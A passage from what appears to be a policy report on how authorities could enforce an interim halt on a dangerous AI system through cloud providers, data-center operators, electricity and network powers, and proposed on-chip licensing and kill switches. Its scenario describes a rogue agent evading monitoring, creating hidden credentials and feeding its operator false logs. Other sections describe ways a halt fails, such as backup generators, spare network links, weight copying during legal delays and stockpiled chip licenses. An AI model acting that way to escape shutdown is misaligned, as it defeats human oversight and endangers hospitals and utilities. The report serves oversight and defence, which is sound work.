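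Smith said the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, including its accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content. These records supported parts of the reporting, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. This suggests that a provider can sometimes find enough evidence in its own files to enforce limits on use. But Microsoft began looking only after journalists had told it what to look for, and it took seven weeks to act. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch facility, within days of the first report. If the data had been the weights of a dangerous model, the halt would have come too late.

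### Cooperation without compulsion

Containing the Conficker worm involved many more companies, and they had no contract with the party they were trying to stop. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet addresses every day and tried them to get new instructions from the worm's author. Researchers worked out how the worm generated these lists, and from early 2009 a coalition later known as the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked the addresses before the author could use them.

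The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national and other domains. The group then had to persuade registries around the world to block names in advance, and most did. The group largely kept the author from commanding the infected machines, but it had much less success cleaning them, and millions remained infected years later.

The halt on Conficker worked because the worm had to go through a channel the participants controlled, and they could predict where it would go next. An AI agent that depends on a known account or repository may have a similar weak point, but one that can choose among thousands of ordinary web services does not. It also helped that none of the registries made money from the worm and that helping to block it earned them goodwill. A cloud company asked to halt a leading developer would be giving up one of its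 largest customers.

### What US law asks of cloud companies

Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposed rule, published in January 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024), would require providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs and report foreign customers who train large AI models that criminals or hostile governments could use for cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the text from March 2025.

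The part about AI training had also lost some of its legal basis by then, because it drew on a second executive order, 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order.

The proposal would give the department something close to a power to halt. It could make a provider restrict or close the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of all customers in a particular country. But Heim and colleagues found that this power would apply only to foreigners with a demonstrated pattern of using American clouds for malicious cyber activity. It would not allow the government to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, and it would not apply to American customers.

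Export controls had a different gap, which let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips rent them in a third country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau concluded that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export.

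Members of Congress have tried to close this gap with legislation. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted technology as it does physical exports. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. On June 26, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. The bill would help detect an activity but would not give anyone the power to stop it.

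The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted under existing export control law. Its new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. This measure combines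 a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer across linked buildings.

The rule makes cloud companies responsible for knowing who is behind an account. It requires them to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An authority that later wanted to halt one of these customers should therefore have better records to use.

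The rule is less useful for halting anything quickly. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license to continue, or they risk losing access to future chips. A training run could finish in that time. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, not on what it is doing. It doesn't cover an American developer that rents chips from an American cloud, even if the developer's model is dangerous.

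## Data-center operators, network carriers and electricity suppliers

If neither the developer nor the cloud provider carries out an interim halt, the issuing authority has to turn to the companies that run the building, its network connections and its electricity supply. These companies can stop the machines without understanding the model, but they cannot separate one model from the rest of the work in the building unless somebody tells them which machines it is using.

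### Who can switch off what

The firm running a model often owns neither the computers nor the building. In a colocation data center, an operator rents out space, power and cooling to tenants that bring their own machines. A tenant may be a cloud provider or a leasing company whose customer runs the model. Google and Meta operate the building, own the computers and run models in the data centers they own.

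The firm running the model can stop its programs and withdraw their access keys. The owner of the computers can switch off individual servers, normally remotely, through a small separate processor that responds even when a server's main software has crashed. The data-center operator can cut the power to one rack, a tenant's locked cage or a whole hall without a password. But many racks have two independent power feeds, so opening only one breaker may not shut anything down. The operator can also unplug the cables that link the tenant to network carriers. An electricity supplier can disconnect only the whole site or one of the lines feeding it.

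When the authority knows which racks to stop, the data-center operator is probably the best of these companies to order. It usually has staff in the building day and night, and it can cut power to those racks in minutes without affecting other tenants. The main obstacle is its contract, which promises the tenant almost uninterrupted power. An operator that cut off a tenant because of a phone call could owe heavy compensation, so it will want a written order and may insist on a court order.

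### The six-rung ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how the US government could stop an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power fast enough. It ranks the possible responses, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom of this table.

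| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
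| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

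The first two rungs already look weak. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests can evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

Officials would need the grid only if the earlier responses had failed. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the system was operating autonomously. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or the people involved might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing those people, so Colgan and colleagues warn against treating all four together as an unlikely coincidence.

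The main scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. It also begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

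The firm in this story could still stop the agent by switching off its own servers, but it would be hard to convince because the hospitals' complaints would contradict its records. The data-center operator might have better evidence, since its power meters and network equipment are separate from the firm's servers and harder for the agent to falsify. If the firm hesitated, the operator could open the breakers for the firm's cage. Colgan and colleagues think that if no company acts voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route, and they regard the grid as a weak backstop at best.

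They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could be in many more places, most of them smaller and less visible than a training site. The scenario avoids this difficulty by putting the agent in a known building.

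It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent moves faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Waiting for a judge makes this worse. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), which discusses the paper, points out that an agent might copy itself during the legal process.

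Cutting power would be even less effective against many commercial services, because their models run in several places at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says that for strong AI systems there is "no single plug to pull". Cutting power is most promising against a large model that needs racks of AI chips, runs in one building and has no copy elsewhere.

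### Why cutting the grid supply does not stop the computers

Operators build most data centers to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once and typically last five to fifteen minutes. Diesel generators start within seconds and usually carry the full load in about a minute. Their fuel often lasts a day or two, and many operators have contracts for emergency deliveries.

Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, 60 data centers disconnected from the grid simultaneously in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A fault on a transmission line had caused several brief dips in voltage, and the data centers' protective equipment responded by switching to backup power. *Data centers can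 vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes a 2026 event in which data centers in Virginia dropped more than 3 gigawatts of demand.

The data centers' sudden disconnection in 2024 left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent a wider failure. Nobody ordered that disconnection, but a utility that enforced a halt by abruptly cutting off a very large site could create the same problem for its other customers. The utility would do better to reduce the supply in stages, which would give the tenant more warning.

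Some data centers also have their own power plants. xAI, for example, has used gas turbines at its Memphis data center. If a site can run entirely on its own turbines, disconnecting it from the grid won't stop it, and an authority would have to order the operator to shut down the turbines or the gas company to stop supplying them. By contrast, some new AI sites have less backup power than an ordinary data center. Microsoft said in 2025 that the grid supply at its Atlanta site was reliable enough for it to do without backup generators and batteries for the AI chips. Those chips would stop almost immediately in a power cut. An authority therefore needs to know how a site gets its power to predict what a grid order will achieve.

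A power cut to a colocation building would also affect the other tenants, which might include a bank or a hospital that keeps patient records there. It would erase the computers' working memory, including the state of a running agent, and put the logs at risk. Few rules deal with this loss of evidence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specified what someone stopping an AI system must preserve.

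### A site with 48 hours of fuel

Suppose the agent in the Brown scenario occupies racks that draw 3 megawatts in a building that draws 30. The building has ten minutes of battery power and 48 hours of diesel, or about 100,000 gallons at full load. At hour zero, the utility disconnects the building.

| What the order covers | What happens | When the computers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply only, with no fuel deliveries | Batteries take over, then generators | About hour 48 |
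| Grid supply only, with fuel deliveries | Six or seven tanker trucks a day keep the generators running | They keep running |
| Grid supply at hour zero and generators from hour 12 | The operator shuts down the generators when the second order arrives | About ten minutes after hour 12 |
| Grid supply and generators from hour zero | The operator prevents the generators from starting, and the batteries run down | After about ten minutes |
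| Grid supply, generators and batteries from hour zero | The operator disconnects all three | Immediately |

An order that covers only grid power therefore gives the agent two more days, which is ample time to copy the weights out of the building. The same diesel could power the agent's racks for nearly three weeks if the equipment could run efficiently at low power and the operator shut down every other tenant, which would take the hospital's records offline.

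Including the generators in the order solves the timing problem only if the operator obeys. An operator willing to keep its generators off could instead open the breakers for the agent's racks and leave everyone else's power on, which would make the grid order unnecessary. If the operator refused, officials would have to enter the building, stop the fuel trucks or wait for the tanks to empty.

### Emergency powers over electricity

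The US government's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, enacted in 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) traces its history. In an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order temporary connections between facilities and require companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity. The emergency may arise from a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes".

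The Department of Energy can use this power quickly. On October 11, 2026, it received a request from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, and it issued the order the next day. The order lasted from October 13 to 16. According to the department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), PJM could direct backup generators to run as a last resort before or during the most serious level of grid emergency. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that the order allowed large customers to be moved onto backup power.

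PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), sent in June to seek an earlier order, explains how this would work. Transmission owners would work with local distribution companies to bring backup power online within 15 minutes at data centers and other sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. PJM also asked the department to make clear that this could include "disconnecting large loads from utility source powers".

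Physically, that is very close to what a utility would do in an interim halt. But PJM wanted data centers to leave the grid and keep computing on their own generators, so that homes would not lose power. The Department of Energy's July order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), requires the generators to operate when PJM calls on them. For a halt, they would have to stay off. The order also exempts backup generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control and other critical facilities. An order to halt an AI system would need similar exemptions, which could keep the target running if it shared a generator with a critical service.

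A Secretary of Energy might cite the phrase "other causes" to use section 202(c) against a dangerous AI system. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as broad enough to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. Since 2000, though, the department has mainly used it to keep power plants available, connect grids and call on backup generators. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington limited it to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response". An AI agent attacking utilities might pose such a risk, but one stealing hospital records probably would not. Even in the first case, the Secretary would have to argue that the power to require the delivery of electricity includes the power to prevent it.

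Section 215A of the same act comes somewhat closer. It allows the Secretary to order emergency measures after the President identifies a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack on equipment essential to the grid. But the cyberattack must be a malicious act, and it is unclear whether an agent pursuing a goal nobody intended would meet that test. The measures must also protect the grid or restore its reliability, so the provision offers little help against an agent that harms something other than the grid.

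A legally doubtful order might still work for a while. The department began its effort to keep a Michigan coal plant open in May 2025, and the appeals court reviewing it ruled sixteen months later. In November 2026 the department issued another order to keep the plant available, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). An interim halt needs far less than sixteen months. However, a data-center owner facing an immediate shutdown would probably ask a court within hours to suspend the order, and a utility that doubted the order might wait for the court's decision.

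Texas law deals more explicitly with disconnection. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting data centers and other large users during grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. The law mainly targets sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. New sites of that size need equipment that lets their utility cut their power when it is already cutting off other customers. In some emergencies, the grid operator can also have large customers run their backup generators or reduce their demand.

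This gives Texas some of the switches and procedures that an interim halt would need. But Texas can use them only during an electricity shortage, and a dangerous agent can operate when the state has power to spare. A customer can also comply by switching to its own generators, which keeps its computers running. The 30-megawatt building in the worked example wouldn't be covered anyway, because it is below both the Texas threshold and the one PJM used in June.

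Federal regulators are now writing more rules for data centers, also to protect the grid. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, to prepare new standards for large computing sites and make the changes needed to register the companies responsible, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory "ride-through" rules soon, which would require data centers to stay connected during brief disturbances so that thousands of megawatts of demand do not drop off the grid at once.

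The new rules could still help with a halt indirectly. A register would give authorities a list of companies to call. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends making data centers flexible enough to reduce their demand quickly. An operator that regularly pauses AI work to help the grid will have practiced much of what a halt requires. But reducing demand would not satisfy an order to stop one agent unless the operator could choose which work to pause.

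A new law alone would not make a rapid power shutdown possible, although Heatmap describes the obstacle as primarily legal. If Congress gave the Secretary a clear power to disconnect dangerous AI systems, the site in the example could still run for 48 hours. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm similarly found that when somebody could have stopped an AI agent but did not, they more often lacked the technical capacity than the legal authority.

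### Cutting the network connections

An authority can also leave the computers switched on but disconnect them from outside networks. This stops an agent from sending commands to outside systems and people outside from using the model. Computation inside the building can continue, and a training run may go on for weeks if its data is already there.

The transit providers that connect a data center to the wider internet can shut off their links, and internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another, can disconnect a tenant's equipment. But large tenants often buy service from several carriers so that one failure will not take them offline. If three of four carriers obey an order, routers can automatically move the traffic to the fourth, often within minutes. The tenant may also have a private line to a cloud provider, a cable to another company in the same building, or a cellular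 modem that its engineers use when the main network fails.

One missed connection can defeat the halt because an agent needs very little bandwidth to keep controlling systems it has already entered. Stealing the weights takes more bandwidth, and over a modem that sends 100 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours instead of minutes. An incomplete disconnection may therefore delay the spread of the model but do almost nothing to stop an attack in progress.

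The colocation operator can do much of this work at one location. The tenant's cables to carriers and neighboring companies normally pass through rooms that the operator controls, and the operator keeps records of them for billing. It can unplug them together, which is much simpler than ordering each carrier to act separately, and then search the cage for wireless equipment. This still requires the operator's cooperation or a legal power to compel the operator to act, and Colgan and colleagues consider the existing powers over networks unsuitable, untested or both.

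*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a far more drastic network disconnection, shutting down the whole internet in response to an AI system that has already spread around the world and poses a catastrophic threat. An interim halt on one tenant is a much smaller job, but disconnecting the tenant's cage will not stop a copy running elsewhere or revoke credentials the agent has given to another program.

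If an AI system is confined to one building, disconnecting it from the network preserves the contents of the machines' memory, which a power cut would erase, and the operator can reconnect the machines if the alarm proves false. Investigators still have to work quickly, because an agent that controls its servers can delete or rewrite their logs while it is isolated. The operator should first cut every outside connection at the same time and save its own power and traffic records. Specialists can then copy the tenant's memory and disks, if they can do so safely, before the operator opens both breakers on each rack to cut the power.

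## Controls built into AI chips

Any company that can halt an AI system can also refuse or delay. A control built into the chip could stop it even if the developer, the cloud provider and the data-center operator all wanted it to keep working. The authority ordering the halt would go to whoever manages the control, probably the chip's designer or a government agency. With some designs, the authority would not need to know where the chip was. No AI chip on the market is known to have such a control yet, so the designs are mostly proposals.

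Most of these controls depend on digital signatures. An issuer signs a short message with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip contains the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. The chip can therefore recognize a genuine permission or command no matter who delivers it.

### Location verification

The simplest control lets an authority estimate where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It is probably much nearer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed and rarely take the direct route. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The owner can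 delay the replies to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless a machine closer to the server has the chip's key.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could do the signing.

Knowing a chip's location would help an authority work out which country it is in, and perhaps which company to approach, but would not stop the chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius in Northern Virginia contains dozens of data centers. Some proposals add region locking, which would disable a chip that could not confirm its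 location.

### Kill commands and expiring licenses

One way to disable a chip remotely is to send it a signed command that names it. The chip checks the signature and shuts itself down. To enforce a halt this way, the issuer needs the chip's identifying number and a connection to it. The owner can therefore block the command by disconnecting the chip from outside networks, and a training run can continue without those networks.

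Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a signed license that has not expired. The issuer can halt the chip by declining to renew the license, even if nobody knows where the chip is. The owner can't avoid the halt by disconnecting the chip, because it then can't receive a renewal.

Ansari describes a version from the research organization RAND in which a chip with an expired license falls to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have. That slowdown would cripple a large training run, but 10,000 slowed chips would still have the combined speed of 100 unrestricted ones. That might be enough to keep a dangerous agent running slowly, so a halt on inference would need the chips to stop completely.

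A more detailed design, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a circuit that the chip needs and holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the issuer signs it, and the block checks the signature before adding to the allowance. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old license. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuit and the chip stops working properly.

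Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this allowance is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

A chip's license can be limited by the amount of work the chip does or by calendar date. If the limit is on work, a chip in storage keeps its allowance indefinitely, so an owner who expected a halt could stockpile chips with full allowances. A license that expires on a set date prevents this, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

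### How long a halt would take

Suppose each license lasts T days and the same number of chips are due for renewal each day. If the issuer stops renewing licenses, the share of chips still running after t days is 1 − t/T. The average chip stops after T/2 days and the last after T days.

| License length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
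| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |

The average delay can be misleading, because a small but dangerous workload could continue for nearly the full license term, T. Once renewals stopped, a training run on 10,000 chips with 30-day licenses would lose a chip about every four minutes, forcing the developer to keep regrouping the rest. Even with perfect regrouping, the developer could do only as much further computation as the full cluster does in 15 days. But an AI agent that needs eight chips could move to the ones with the newest licenses and run for almost the whole 30 days.

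The average also assumes that owners cannot renew early. If they could, a developer that expected a halt would renew every license the day before, and all its chips would run for another 30 days. To prevent this, the issuer would have to refuse renewals until a license was close to expiring.

Anthropic withdrew its two models a little over four and a half hours after the June letter arrived. To guarantee a halt that fast, licenses would have to last less than five hours. Signing them would not be difficult, since renewing 10 million licenses a day takes only about 116 signatures a second. Reliability is a bigger problem, because a five-hour failure at the issuer would stop every chip it licensed, including chips that hospitals depend on. A grace period would protect them, but it would delay every halt by the same amount.

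Licensing suits a provisional order in one respect, because the issuer can end the halt by renewing the licenses. But licenses cover chips rather than models. If the issuer refuses to renew the licenses for chips running a suspect model, the cloud provider can move the model to other chips. If the issuer refuses to renew the licenses for any of the provider's chips, all the provider's customers lose service. The issuer could instead make each renewal conditional on the provider promising not to run the model, but then the halt would again depend on the provider's honesty.

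### Limits on connections and computation

Large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly, so another proposal would limit the connections between them. Each chip would hold a list of authorized partner chips. It would communicate at full speed with those chips and at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any other. This "fixed set" would make it hard to assemble a large cluster without permission. It would not stop a group that was already running unless the group's authorization could expire. It would also do little to limit inference, which a small group of chips can handle.

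New training methods are weakening this idea. A model with ten billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 20 gigabytes, which take at least 20 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte a second. If the chips exchange results at every step, and a step takes a few seconds, they spend most of their time waiting. But Ansari notes that the chips training INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 20-second exchange takes up less than 1% of the time. Startups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear how well such methods work for the largest models.

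*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a cap on computation. A chip would count its own operations and stop when it reached a threshold. In a month-long training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 10,000 H100s, each chip performs about 10<sup>21</sup>. A chip that spends the month on small, harmless jobs reaches the same count. A cap on each chip would therefore not distinguish one enormous training run from a month of routine work without some other system.

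### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data going to and from the chip. It takes a set of signed rules as input and could count computation across many chips without double-counting, check which data a training run used, or require a license for certain operations.

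To impose a halt, the issuer would send a new rule or let a license lapse. A license covers a whole chip, but in principle a rule could block one model while other customers' work continued on the same hardware. The processor would check each model's weights against a digital fingerprint of the suspect model. But a small change to the weights produces a completely different fingerprint, so the rule would need some way to recognize altered copies.

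The guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Its designers are confident some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. The enclosure could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if it detected an intrusion. The threat of permanent damage deters tampering, but permanently disabling chips would be a poor way to carry out an order that might prove mistaken.

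### What exists now

In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists, and "near-term" means engineers could build it without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear way to be built. The table lists all seven enforcement mechanisms, then location checks and FlexHEG, which Ansari classes as monitoring and verification.

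| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | In use by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control by cloud providers | Currently deployable | Yes, but outside the chip |
| Limits on connections | Speculative in the chip; near-term as outside limits on cluster size | No chip enforces them |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | No |
| Remote slowing or disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative | No |
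| Export controls | Currently deployable | Yes, as law |
| Licenses for computation | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D if the chip enforces them | Only as reporting rules |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for wider production controls | Yes, as law |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Yes, in Nvidia's software |
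| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | No |

The enforcement mechanisms that work today all operate outside the chip, but some components of future on-chip controls already exist. The H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and can produce signed reports about its own state. It also counts its operations, but engineers built those counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

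Ansari distinguishes three kinds of opponent. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which designers can address with existing techniques. A well-funded criminal group could attack the hardware directly. A hostile government could defeat the protection on individual chips, though probably not on thousands, so the greater danger is that it might compromise a whole production line. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible. That standard is reasonable for a treaty but less useful for an interim halt, because inspectors may not discover the tampering until after the halt has failed, and a government that unlocks a few dozen chips can still run a model on them.

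### How long it would take to cover most chips

A control built into new chips does not affect chips already in use. Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every ten months and that, from a certain day, every new chip has the control. After 24 months, the stock is 2<sup>2.4</sup>, or about 5.3, times its original size. The original stock then makes up 19% of the total, and the other 81% has the control. This calculation ignores retired chips, and the result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time.

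| Doubling time | Share covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 18 months | 37% | 60% | 84% |

The uncovered 19% is as much computing power as the whole world had when the first controlled chip went on sale. Developers could in principle still use the old chips to train or run anything they could train or run then. This stock would gradually shrink as owners retired old chips, although owners who feared a halt would have a reason to keep them longer.

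How much computing power a halt would stop, and how quickly, depends on how many chips have the controls and how long their licenses last. If licenses lasted 30 days and the issuer refused all renewals two years after the first controlled chips shipped, about 40% of the world's computing power would stop within 15 days and 81% within 30. The remaining 19%, on chips without the controls, would keep running.

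The two years begin only when controlled chips go on sale. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies started in January 2027, the first controlled chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031. Under the ten-month assumption, coverage would reach 81% between mid-2030 and early 2033.

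Ansari warns that these controls may come too late. Mandating them is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies. A law on American-designed chips would not apply to chips that a Chinese company designs and makes for itself.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill in this area, deals with the location of chips. Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. It was not yet law on December 4, 2026, but the day before, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed,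 according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and congressional leaders were expected to release the package within days.

The bill is meant to catch smuggled chips. A version Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose location checks through trusted servers, but it could also accept regular inspections or a reliable company's statements that it still had all its chips. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

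That record would help an authority decide whom to order to halt. But the June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a region lock or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. The requirements also would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would not help enforce a halt at an American developer's domestic data centers.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the committee's version, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections only have to be "periodic". If an owner can predict the date, it can move smuggled chips away before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also thinks the deadlines are much too long for a technology changing this fast.

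In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

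Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that such controls are infeasible, at least for coarse location checks. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets data-center operators monitor their chips' condition and can indicate where the chips are. It was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

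The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those chips are a small share of the ones Nvidia has sold. Customers install the software themselves, and a smuggler has no reason to do so. Nvidia may still learn something when a chip it sold to a neocloud stops reporting, but by then the chip may be in another country. In a halt, the software could help locate a cooperative company's chips, but it could not shut them down.

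### The dispute over kill switches

Al Ramiah and colleagues want controls built into hardware because such controls would make dangerous training "logistically and technically infeasible" as well as illegal. They compare this with a payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker, so the government does not have to pursue the money afterwards. A license works similarly because the owner must get permission before the chip can continue running. They acknowledge that the hardware is not ready and that a pause would also need chip tracking and international rules.

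Developers are reluctant to halt while their competitors continue, and a licensing system could stop all of them on the same terms. It would also apply to a company such as Google, which owns its data centers and could otherwise be halted only with its own cooperation. These are strong arguments for licensing in a planned, worldwide pause, but weaker ones for an order against one agent, because a provider could usually act faster and with less disruption to its other customers.

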